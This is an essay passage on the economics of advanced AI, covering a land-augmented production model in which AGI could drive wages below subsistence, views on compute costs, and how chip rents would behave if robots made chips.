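Writing for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage sets no minimum wage at all. His model adds land, W, which investment can't increase:

Y = A · L<sup>a</sup> · K<sup>b</sup> · W<sup>c</sup>, with a + b + c = 1

L is all labour, human and artificial, K is physical capital, and A is now the level of technology. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s, the wage is multiplied by s<sup>−c</sup>. With c at 0.1, a hundredfold expansion lowers the wage by 37 percent and a millionfold expansion lowers it by 75 percent. Better technology could offset the fall if it improved by 58 percent in the first case and fourfold in the second.

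Barnett thinks technology may well stay ahead in that race for many years, since AI would speed up research. He expects it to fall behind eventually because technology has physical limits. Even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Wages could buy too little food well before that. In this model, the wage divided by the rent of land is (a/c) · (W/L), and technology cancels out. If AI makes total labour a hundred times as large, a day's pay rents a hundredth as much land, however productive the economy has become. People can still afford to eat if farming improves fast enough to reduce the land needed for each meal accordingly. The danger is greatest if AI and people compete for the same essentials, the supply of those essentials can't grow, and people can't get by with much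 less of them.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the population would shrink. If AI can do the same work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

Such low wages would not necessarily benefit chip owners, because an AI worker's earnings fall along with a human's. Landowners gain at the expense of both chip owners and human workers. Restrepo points out that wages and land income combined still can't fall below their old level. That would help workers who own land, but not tenants who live on their wages.

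Smith accepts the danger and compares it to the fate of horses, which were displaced once the city land used for stables became more valuable for other purposes. In a 2026 introduction to his essay, he calls for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. But he doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce.

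Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance that they do so within a century. Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because people also have income from investments. People without investments would depend on government support or charity. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its earnings.

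### Chips made from sand and copper

Dwarkesh Patel expects the price of compute to fall close to the cost of raw materials and tools once robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

If anyone can build more chips, competition should push the hourly rent towards

r = P · (i + d) / h + c

The hourly rent of a chip is P(i + d)/h + c, where P is the price of the chip, i the yearly return that investors require, d the share of its value the chip loses each year, h the hours it is rented out each year and c the hourly running cost. For a $30,000 chip that loses a quarter of its value each year, with a required return of 10 percent, 8,000 hours of use a year and running costs of 40 cents an hour, the rent is $1.71 an hour. If robots reduced the price of the chip to $3,000, the rent would be 53 cents, most of it for power and buildings.

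Bitcoin mining already works like this. As a reader of Patel's essay pointed out, miners add machines until each one earns little more than its electricity, depreciation and cost of capital.

But cheap chips lead to low rents only if additional compute becomes less valuable. Suppose the work of one chip could produce another chip, including all the materials and machinery, in two years. A year's rent would then be half the price of a chip. In Restrepo's model, that would be true however many chips there were, because each one adds as much as the last. Investors would earn enormous returns and build chips as fast as they could. The formula would still hold, but with a very high i instead of a low r.

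The purchase price of a chip would fall in either case. Its rent would fall as far only if something else ran short, such as land, physical equipment or worthwhile problems. Patel's cheap compute therefore depends on the kind of diminishing returns he doubts when he argues that millions of AI engineers would keep their value.

Reaching that point requires automating much more than chip design. Machines would have to mine and refine the materials, make the wafers and the lithography equipment, build the factories and power plants, and produce more robots. Lithography, which Dylan Patel expects to be the tightest limit by 2030, would be especially hard to automate because a few specialists make the mirrors in its machines.

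One step that machines can't do is enough to limit how far the cost of chips falls and how fast their number grows. If robots cut nine tenths of a chip's cost by 90 percent and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the chip still costs 19 percent of what it did before. The effect on quantity can be worse. If the supply of mirrors for lithography machines grows by 20 percent a year and each chip needs as much lithography as before, the number of chips can't grow faster than that, however cheap the other steps become. Chip rents would then stay high, and the mirror makers could collect much of the profit.

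The people who do those last steps could become very well paid. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the pay of workers who are essential to producing AI rises faster than total output. If routine workers can produce AI by themselves, everyone's pay grows in line with output instead. Lithography specialists could therefore keep earning more after AI has taken over most software engineering, until machines can build the lithography equipment too.
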